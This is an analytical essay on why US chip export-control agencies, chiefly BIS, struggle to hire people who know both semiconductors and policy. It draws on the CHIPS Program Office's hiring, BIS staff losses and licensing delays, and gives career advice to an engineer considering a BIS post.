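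If the shortage exists mainly because the field is new, it should ease as the first recruits gain experience. That depends on those recruits staying and on others joining them, even though there is no standard route into the field. Few universities teach export controls, fellowships are short, and BIS's policy-analysis requirement is hard to meet without already having a similar job.

The chip industry also has trouble keeping engineers. Karsten and Koslosky describe waves of hiring and layoffs, and technical experts who see no way to advance except by moving into management. Some of these people might well try policy if they thought a chip company would later rehire them at the same level or higher.

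### The CHIPS Program Office

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to subsidise chip factories and related facilities in the United States. The department created the CHIPS Program Office within NIST to spend the money. The office had to judge the plans of companies such as Intel and TSMC and negotiate with their executives, so it needed people from industry, finance and government. Its hiring is a useful test of whether chip experts will work for the government, although its main hiring powers covered only US citizens.

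Michael Schmidt, the director of the CHIPS Program Office, was its first employee and started in September 2022. By the following June the office had about 100 people. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *NIST Surpassed Hiring Goals for CHIPS* (2024) counted 149 hires by 11 September 2023 for this office and a sister office for research, against a goal of 135 by the end of that month. The Program Office later peaked at 180 people, Schmidt said in ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026).

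The recruits included former chief technology officers at GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, and people who had worked at Intel or spent 30 years in the industry. Others came from Goldman Sachs and the investment firm Blackstone. Todd Fisher, who ran the investment side, came from KKR, a private-equity firm. Some had retired and came back to work, but Fisher was more impressed by the younger people who gave up good private salaries in the middle of their careers. "I just don't think we have tried that much," he said of attracting such people to government, in Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*

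The office had unusual advantages in hiring. Congress let it spend $780 million, or 2 percent of the $39 billion, on administration, and it had no real limit on headcount. It had direct-hire authority and could make "excepted" appointments, which skip most of the normal hiring process. The law allowed up to 25 appointments at salaries as high as the vice president's, now $284,600. Even if the office filled all 25, most of its staff must have earned closer to normal federal pay.

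It also recruited through personal contacts because the private-sector staff it needed rarely applied on their own, as Sara Meyers, its first chief operating officer, explains in the Roosevelt Institute's *Staff Up Quickly and Competently*. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped persuade candidates. Schmidt thinks five or ten people joined after hearing him and Fisher on a finance podcast. Younger candidates worried about money and their careers, and recruiters told them they could make a difference quickly and then go back to industry. Hiring took 67 days on average, compared with 101 across the government in fiscal 2024.

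Ethics rules didn't prevent this either. The office required new staff to sell broad categories of shares and checked for conflicts before sending an offer letter, so candidates knew what they would have to give up.

Most of this account comes from the people who ran the office, who have an obvious interest in its reputation. The inspector general criticised the office for never assessing which skills it needed or lacked. Meyers thought this absurd, given how fast the office had hired. She is right that it hired quickly, but that doesn't show whether it got the right engineers. The inspector general's staffing figures don't separate chip experts from bankers or lawyers.

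BIS also couldn't copy everything the office did. Schmidt and Fisher both believe the best people came because the office had money to spend, and that a purely analytical job would have attracted fewer of them. BIS has no factories to fund, but it can stop a shipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which might appeal to some of the same people. Its engineers need top-secret clearances, so better hiring powers alone might not be enough for them to start work in 67 days.

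Money is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Meyers estimates that an experienced employee costs about $250,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, the 38 engineers in BIS's 2027 request would cost $9.5 million a year, or 4 percent of its 2026 budget.

The office's staff were also easy to remove. In early March 2025 the Trump administration fired 40 of them, a few days after 20 others had accepted an offer to resign. That made 60 out of about 140, according to Reuters figures reported by SiliconANGLE (2025). Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025) counted 42 people hired under the CHIPS Act among 73 fired, a total that may include the research office. Meyers blames the two-year probation that came with the excepted appointments, which had let the office hire quickly.

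The extent of the cuts after that is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk ally leading CHIPS Act office purge* put the remaining staff at 14 percent in its headline. The article says the administration planned to keep five probationary employees but kept 22, so the headline figure may cover only probationary staff rather than the whole office.

The work continued under an Investment Accelerator, which President Trump created at the end of March 2025 to take over the subsidy deals (Jones, 2025, *Trump sets up new office to manage CHIPS Act*). GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports nine new projects since July 2025, for a total of 49. Schmidt said in early 2026 that the office was hiring again and that many of the new people were pretty good. Candidates for one senior post, advertised in NIST's *Job Opportunity Chief Portfolio Management Officer*, only had to email a résumé to a named person,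 and the office preferred chip industry experience. The etch engineer who struggled with BIS's policy requirement would have found that notice much easier to understand, although the post was far too senior.

### Which explanations hold up

The CHIPS Program Office hired chip experts despite low pay, citizenship rules and distance, though some may have worked remotely. This is evidence against the idea that these obstacles make it impossible for the government to hire such experts. Secrecy also seems less important, because recruiters who know people in the industry don't need to read their publications. The lack of a career path seems more important, since the office found candidates itself and told them how they could return to industry.

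The table ranks the explanations by strength of evidence, which may differ from the size of their effect. Pay could well matter more than its rank suggests, because nobody knows how many engineers never considered applying.

| Explanation | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The field is new | Broad AI chip controls are only four years old | Doesn't explain why engineers with one half of the knowledge don't apply |
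| 2. Citizenship | Six in ten new advanced-degree graduates are international students | Only 22% of working engineers are non-citizens; matters less for think tanks |
| 3. No ladder | Chip experts joined when an office recruited them directly | That office also had a huge budget and a famous mission |
| 4. Pay | Industry salaries have risen much faster than federal pay | Lawyers face a pay gap too, and many still do both |
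| 5. Narrow specialisation | One to two years of training for engineers new to chips | Explains little about engineers learning policy |
| 6. Distance | Fabs are mostly far from Washington | Engineers often move for work |
| 7. Trade secrecy | Engineers can't publish much of their work | No figures |

The table leaves out job insecurity because the firings of 2025 came too late to explain a shortage in 2023. They could easily make a shortage worse, though, since an engineer who remembers what happened to the CHIPS staff has good reason to ask about probation before leaving a permanent job.

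### When a team is enough

It may be a mistake to look for people who are experts in both fields. 80,000 Hours thinks many roles need only modest technical depth, and several experts it consulted especially valued people who could act as a "bridge" between technical and policy conversations. These people need to understand engineers' explanations and lawyers' concerns, which takes much less time than training as both an engineer and a lawyer.

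The CHIPS Program Office formed a small team for each big applicant, with a senior person who could deal with a chief executive and younger people who were good at analysis and finance. Specialists in national security, the environment and other subjects contributed where needed, and few of the people involved could have done each other's jobs.

At the 2023 hearing on BIS, the trade lawyer Giovanna Cinelli complained that exporters might need "a technical person, an economist and a lawyer" to follow the bureau's rules. Small exporters can't afford all three, but a team with that mix of skills is reasonable for an agency with hundreds of staff.

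A team of specialists is enough if the work divides into questions that each member can answer and there is time to combine the answers. For example, an engineer, a trade analyst and a lawyer can handle an application to sell H200s together, because they have weeks to do their parts and each can see roughly where their part ends.

Pairing an engineer with a lawyer fails when spotting a mistake takes both kinds of knowledge, as it did with the link-speed limit in the 2022 chip rule. An engineer could have confirmed the A100's speed and a lawyer could have written a clear rule around it, both doing their jobs correctly, and the mistake would have remained. To catch it, somebody had to think about the circuit and the incentive the rule created at the same time. A team can ask its engineer to look for ways around every draft, but only if someone knows enough to ask.

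Some people also have to work alone. An export control officer in a foreign data centre can't always call an engineer when the operator gives an odd explanation. An expert witness has to answer a defence lawyer's next question without help. A congressional aide may have ten minutes to decide whether a late amendment would exempt half the chips in a bill. They need to know enough about both subjects to recognise a wrong answer immediately, though they don't need to be able to design a processor.

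Small organisations have the same problem because they can't afford many specialists. A think tank with three people working on compute can't hire a chip designer, a trade analyst, a lawyer and someone who reads Chinese. It will do better with people who each cover two subjects, plus outside advisers who can check the hard parts.

The person in charge may also need both kinds of knowledge. Schmidt and Fisher had hoped that lawyers would settle the final contracts with the chip companies. But by June 2024 the negotiations had stalled over who would bear which risks, and the two had to learn the legal details themselves. They spent days going through them in a conference room at TSMC's headquarters in Taiwan. They could call their lawyers during breaks, but only someone who understood both the deal and the law could decide which terms to give up.

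If one in five jobs needs real knowledge of both chips and policy, the American field needs about 30 to 100 people who have it. The one-in-five figure is a guess, but a shortage of that size would be far easier to fix than one that covered every job. An employer could train several of these people by moving good engineers into rule-writing for a year, and lawyers into classification work.

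## Deciding whether to take a post

An engineer who learns export law and joins an agency can find that its leaders don't want an engineer's advice. Anyone with an offer should ask whether the employer will use their expertise, how long the post is likely to last, whether the work does any good and what jobs it could lead to. Most of the evidence on these questions concerns BIS, the field's biggest employer, which has had a difficult two years.

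### Will the expertise be used?

BIS has lost many of the people a newcomer would learn from. Bloomberg investigated the agency in April 2026, and Transport Topics published the findings in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Headcount had fallen by 101, or 19 percent, since 2024, according to OPM, which means it went from about 530 employees to about 430. BIS had funding for some 630 positions in 2026, so perhaps 200 were empty that spring.

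At least 15 licensing officers had left BIS, as had the director in charge of semiconductor licences. Ten of the 12 most senior jobs in the licensing unit had turned over since the start of 2025, and nine of the senior officials who left had been at BIS for at least a decade. An engineer who joins now may get responsibility sooner but will have fewer colleagues who remember why a threshold was set at its current level.

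Reports of losing about a fifth of staff refer to three different bodies. OPM's 19 percent is for BIS as a whole. Bloomberg estimated from LinkedIn profiles and interviews that nearly a fifth of the 218 people in the licensing unit had left. In a July letter, Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, put the loss across the whole Commerce Department at roughly 20 percent.

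Political control of licensing also seems to have tightened. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final say. Earlier under secretaries rarely dealt with individual applications. BIS handles about 120 applications each working day, and spending two minutes on each would take Kessler four hours, so he presumably looks closely at only some of them.

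The White House replied that BIS was "taking a nimble and hands-on approach" and that the days of rubber-stamping were over. A person familiar with the bureau's operations called the account of Lutnick's involvement false and said that many of those who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked. The critics are anonymous too, so it is hard to know whom to believe about individual incidents. But the person defending the bureau agreed that the administration had taken more control of its work, and denied only that this had caused a backlog. That control may matter more to a candidate than the backlog does.

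Licences have certainly become slower, though the published averages measure different things.

| Average wait | Applications covered | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 38 days | All those BIS processed | Fiscal 2023 |
| 62 days | All those BIS processed | 2025 |
| 76 days | Chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain, as reported by chip companies | First half of 2025 |

The 38 and 62 days both come from BIS's annual reports, as the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) notes, so it is fair to say the average wait rose by more than half. Comparing 76 with 38 is less fair. The person familiar with BIS pointed out that chips going to allies need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist, so the 76 days may reflect unusually hard cases. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export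 Licensing Process* also found waits far above 38 days, but its survey leans towards chip-related exports. The official averages leave out undecided applications, even those that have been stuck for a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, according to its *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*. That is 20 percent fewer than in fiscal 2023. The bureau's defender blamed a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. Those could explain most of the drop, since 43 days is 12 percent of a year. They explain the longer waits less well, because fewer applications should have shortened the queue. Other likely causes are the staff losses, the reviews by political leaders and a licensing pause that reportedly lasted for months in early 2025, though Kessler has told staff there was no pause.

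The affiliates rule shows how trade talks can override the work of experts. The rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, extended licence requirements to any foreign company at least half owned by companies on the Entity List and certain other lists. Those listed companies had been able to keep buying through subsidiaries. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, write that the rule brought tens of thousands more companies under control with one day's notice. Days later China announced sweeping limits on rare-earth magnets, citing the rule as part of its justification. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of a truce between the US and Chinese presidents.

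Career staff had reportedly warned Kessler that the rule would be hard to implement, a claim disputed by the person familiar with BIS. Even if they did, a warning about implementation doesn't show that they foresaw China's reaction. A China specialist who spent the summer of 2025 working out how to trace corporate ownership would have seen the resulting rule in force for about six weeks.

Work on the Entity List has had a similar fate. Warren's letter says BIS had added nobody since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 additions in 2023, and cites a Reuters report that it had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. (Her letter also asks why there were "only" four additions in 2026, apparently meaning four published notices.)

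A candidate can ask a future manager when an engineer last changed a decision, and how many of the division's recommendations are waiting for approval higher up. Former employees may answer more freely. A candidate for a think tank job can similarly ask which officials requested research in the past year and what they did with it.

### What has changed since the summer of 2026

BIS has become more active. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reported that the agency had been relatively quiet for 18 months but was signalling more regulation in the second half of 2026. The remote-access rule followed in November. It covered five new countries and, as Morrison Foerster explain, restored earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries. The depleted licensing unit will therefore have more to do.

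That should increase demand for engineers, but the rule is weak evidence of their influence, since BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. BIS had hoped to have 100 more staff by July, which would have brought it roughly back to its 2024 size. Applicants could ask whether it met that target and how many of the new staff went into licensing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule suspended until 10 January 2027. At the same time, China suspended its own controls on 16 American organisations for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Anyone considering a post that involves corporate ownership should see what happens in January before accepting.

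The most serious new allegations are about enforcement, which had looked like the healthiest part of BIS. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported on 3 December that investigators had turned to the FBI because their cases had stalled. One former official said that cases "died inside Commerce," and dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips had virtually stopped in 2025, according to the extract in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026).

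BIS had said in November that enforcement was at "an all-time high". Its penalties did rise steeply in 2025, but penalties lag behind enforcement work. The Cadence settlement that year, for example, was about sales to a university that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015. Fines can therefore rise steeply while new cases are making no progress.

The department's account of the Megaspeed case is more encouraging. Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump calls for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia faces new scrutiny* that Nvidia asked to meet a BIS employee in August 2025, while BIS was looking into whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. The staff declined. When Nvidia replied that Kessler had said it could talk to them, the staff forwarded the messages to Kessler, who told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". If this is accurate, Kessler supported his staff when they turned down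 one of the world's most powerful companies.

But it comes from an unnamed official at the department under scrutiny, and House Democrats have asked for the documents. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that most of the critical account also comes from unnamed officials and that there are no public charges. It quotes President Trump saying of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December, and an investigator with an offer from BIS would be better off waiting until then to answer.

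### Will the post last?

A permanent federal job is less secure than it was, particularly in the first year. According to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), in April 2025 the government let agencies consider factors beyond performance and conduct, such as whether keeping someone would advance the organisation's goals, when deciding whether to keep probationary staff. A good engineer can therefore lose a job during probation because the agency's priorities have changed.

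At the 11 agencies GAO studied, about 19 percent of probationary employees left in 2025, compared with 15 percent of all staff. E&E News' *Under Trump 2.0, new feds make a quick exit* reports that 78.6 percent of the probationary employees who left did so voluntarily, while 17.8 percent were fired, laid off or had appointments that expired. So about 3.4 percent of all probationary employees lost their jobs against their will.

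That is lower than the news of mass firings might suggest, and probably too low for this field. The voluntary group includes people who took an offer to resign, some of whom surely expected to be fired otherwise. Averages also hide small offices that lost nearly everyone. Bloomberg reported that the International Policy Office at BIS, which worked with allies on export controls, was vacant by April 2026. About half of the roughly 85 people in the office that deals with foreign technology had also gone.

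An office can be at risk even if it dates from the sitting president's own earlier term. The International Policy Office and the CHIPS Program Office, which lost 60 people in early 2025, both date from the Biden administration, but the foreign-technology office goes back to an executive order from Trump's first term. A candidate can judge the risk better by checking whether a law requires the work than by asking which president started it. Somebody has to decide licence applications under any president, but the government can legally close an office for talking to allies.

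The timing of an offer also matters, because someone who starts before January 2028 will normally finish a year's probation before the next president takes office.

BIS's budgets favour enforcement over licensing, so an enforcement post is easier to get, though not necessarily safer. If Congress pays for hundreds of new agents and later cuts the funding, the newest will have the least protection. Licensing has had about the same number of positions for a decade, which is bad for promotion but suggests that Congress won't suddenly remove them. No manager can promise much about the future of either kind of post. BIS officials told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from planning beyond the next budget request, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025).

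Nonprofits depend on grants instead. A new president can't fire their researchers, but a foundation that changes its priorities can close a whole team. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington nonprofit that campaigned for rules on advanced AI, has shut down. Candidates should ask how many funders pay for the post, when the current grant ends and how many months the organisation could go on without a new one. If one funder pays for the post through a two-year grant and the organisation has three months of reserves, the post is effectively a two-year job, even if the contract has no end date. That can still be a good offer for someone who wants to publish and move on.

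### Will the work do good?

The best recent evidence for chip controls is that China is still short of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the biggest American one, and Erich Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Few companies would smuggle Nvidia's chips if Huawei could sell them enough good ones.

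Grunewald's estimate is also awkward for supporters of the controls, because it means that many chips are smuggled past them. But it strengthens the case for enforcement jobs. If the rules already make chips scarce and smuggling undoes much of the effect, an engineer who helps to catch smugglers may achieve more than one who helps to write another rule.

Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own industry. President Trump made this argument on 20 November, saying that if Americans don't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". He still wanted to sell China only older chips. Imran Khalid, in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), cites a US-China Business Council survey of its members in which 82 percent of companies with long delays said a Chinese or other non-American supplier could take the order.

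The survey is good evidence that American companies lose sales when licensing is slow, but weak evidence about AI chips, because the council's members also sell many other industrial goods and companies waiting for licences have a reason to stress the harm. The controls have probably sped up a drive for self-sufficiency that was already under way, while keeping the best chips scarce for now.

Whether that is a good trade depends largely on how important the next few years are. Someone who expects AI to become decisive for military power or human safety by 2030 should value a delay highly, even if China has a stronger chip industry afterwards. If they instead expect a long rivalry with no such turning point, they should worry more about what China can make in 2040. People who disagree about chip controls often also disagree about how much the next few years matter.

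The affiliates rule is the best recent evidence that controls raise international tension. China's response threatened supplies of magnets that American manufacturers need. But China can hardly have prepared such a broad response in only a few days, so the rule may have been more the occasion for it than the cause.

Some evidence also supports the worry about concentrated power. The November rule exempts American-owned companies, which gives the big American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in the five countries the rule added. Kessler has also reportedly told companies to call him if they want a licence approved. A system in which sales worth billions depend on a phone call to one official invites favouritism, even if he has never misused that power.

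These arguments affect each post differently. The complaint about delays is a reason to hire more licensing officers, so even a critic of the controls could do useful work by getting harmless exports approved quickly. Supporters of the controls may find the job harder, because BIS has approved sales of hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China this year. An officer who thinks those sales are dangerous can object but will still have to process them. Anyone who couldn't bear to do that would be happier at a think tank, where they can publish their objections.

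### What comes after?

Experience at BIS is valuable in Washington. Former officials have gone to the law firm Akin, the Semiconductor Industry Association and IAPS, among others. Law360's *Ex-DOJ, Commerce Dept. Leaders Open Export Controls Shop* reports that two former federal prosecutors who spent years on export controls and related work at the Justice and Commerce Departments are starting their own firm. All of these people had backgrounds in law, policy or the military. A process engineer who leaves BIS will most likely go to the compliance department of a chip or equipment company. The engineer could also return to a fab, but the machines will have changed during four years away.

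Section 207 of the federal criminal code limits what former officials may do for a new employer.

| Former official | What the law forbids | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who worked personally and substantially on a case with named parties | Trying to influence the government on that case for someone else | For life |
| A manager who was responsible for such a case in their last year | The same | Two years |
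| A senior official | Trying to influence their old department or agency on almost any official matter for someone else | One year |

An officer who reviewed Nvidia's application to sell 2,000 H200s can never argue for that application on Nvidia's behalf, but could still join Nvidia and submit its next one. Advising colleagues without contacting the government is also usually legal, as long as the former official doesn't disclose confidential information. Lawyers have stricter professional rules. Ordinary GS employees, even at GS-15, don't normally count as senior.

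The lifetime ban usually doesn't cover work on a rule that applies to a whole industry, because such a rule isn't a case with named parties. An engineer who helped write the remote-access rule could therefore join a cloud company and lobby BIS to weaken it a month later.

Other limits begin before an official leaves. An official who is looking for a job at a company must stay out of matters that would affect it. The chip industry is so concentrated that an engineer who approaches Nvidia, AMD and Intel at once may have little left to work on. Because BIS engineers have access to intelligence, they must also submit any later writing that touches on it for security review for the rest of their lives. The review can delay a former engineer at a think tank who wants to respond to a new rule within a week.

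The law does little about subtler kinds of influence. An officer who hopes to work for a chip company might go easy on it without ever discussing a job. It is hard to show how often this happens, but companies clearly see an opportunity in BIS's loss of experience. Timura and Toussaint, lawyers at Gibson Dunn, tell exporters that new policymakers and lost institutional memory could allow new approaches, including simpler controls. If the same companies hire the experts BIS has lost, they may know the history of a rule better than the officials they lobby. Someone who worries about this can decide before joining BIS which companies they would refuse to work for in the first two years after leaving.

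### A process engineer considers BIS

A process engineer who worked on semiconductors at a university described this kind of decision in a public forum post. The engineer saw about a 20 percent chance of an offer from BIS for a technical job on chip exports. Taking the job would mean an expensive and unwelcome move across the country. The engineer believed in compute governance but doubted that the job would give them any influence, given the direction of federal policy. Their current job was comfortable but had no path into AI policy.

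The engineer doesn't have to settle all this before getting an offer, because applying takes little effort and they don't have to move unless they accept. For now, it would be useful to find out which division the job is in. Work on equipment licences would draw directly on a process engineer's knowledge, which is scarcer now that so many experienced people have left. Enforcement work could use it too, to help determine whether a shipment needed a licence. A general post spent mostly on tariff investigations would be much less attractive.

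The engineer is right to doubt that they would have much influence over national policy. The November rule suggests that even BIS's leaders may not have had much. But a technical official can still influence individual cases, such as whether a Chinese fab gets a machine it couldn't easily replace. If that doesn't seem worth moving for, the engineer should probably stay where they are.

Job security is the strongest argument against the move, but a university employee may not have to give it up. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a university lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more, if both sides agree. The engineer could move to Washington temporarily, learn how licensing works and return to the same job if BIS changed direction. If BIS prefers an ordinary appointment, the engineer could ask the university for unpaid leave.

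The engineer also hoped the job would help them get a more influential one later. It probably would, since employers in this field value time at BIS and rarely see applicants who know how a fab works. But the engineer could start with a smaller commitment, such as commenting on the November rule by 19 January or applying for a remote fellowship, and would soon learn whether they enjoy the work.

The engineer should accept an offer if the job is mainly about chipmaking equipment, the manager can describe a recent decision that an engineer changed, and the university will keep their place open. If the university won't, the engineer would be giving up a secure job for a year's probation at an agency that has recently lost a fifth of its staff, and should accept only if they wanted to leave the university anyway.
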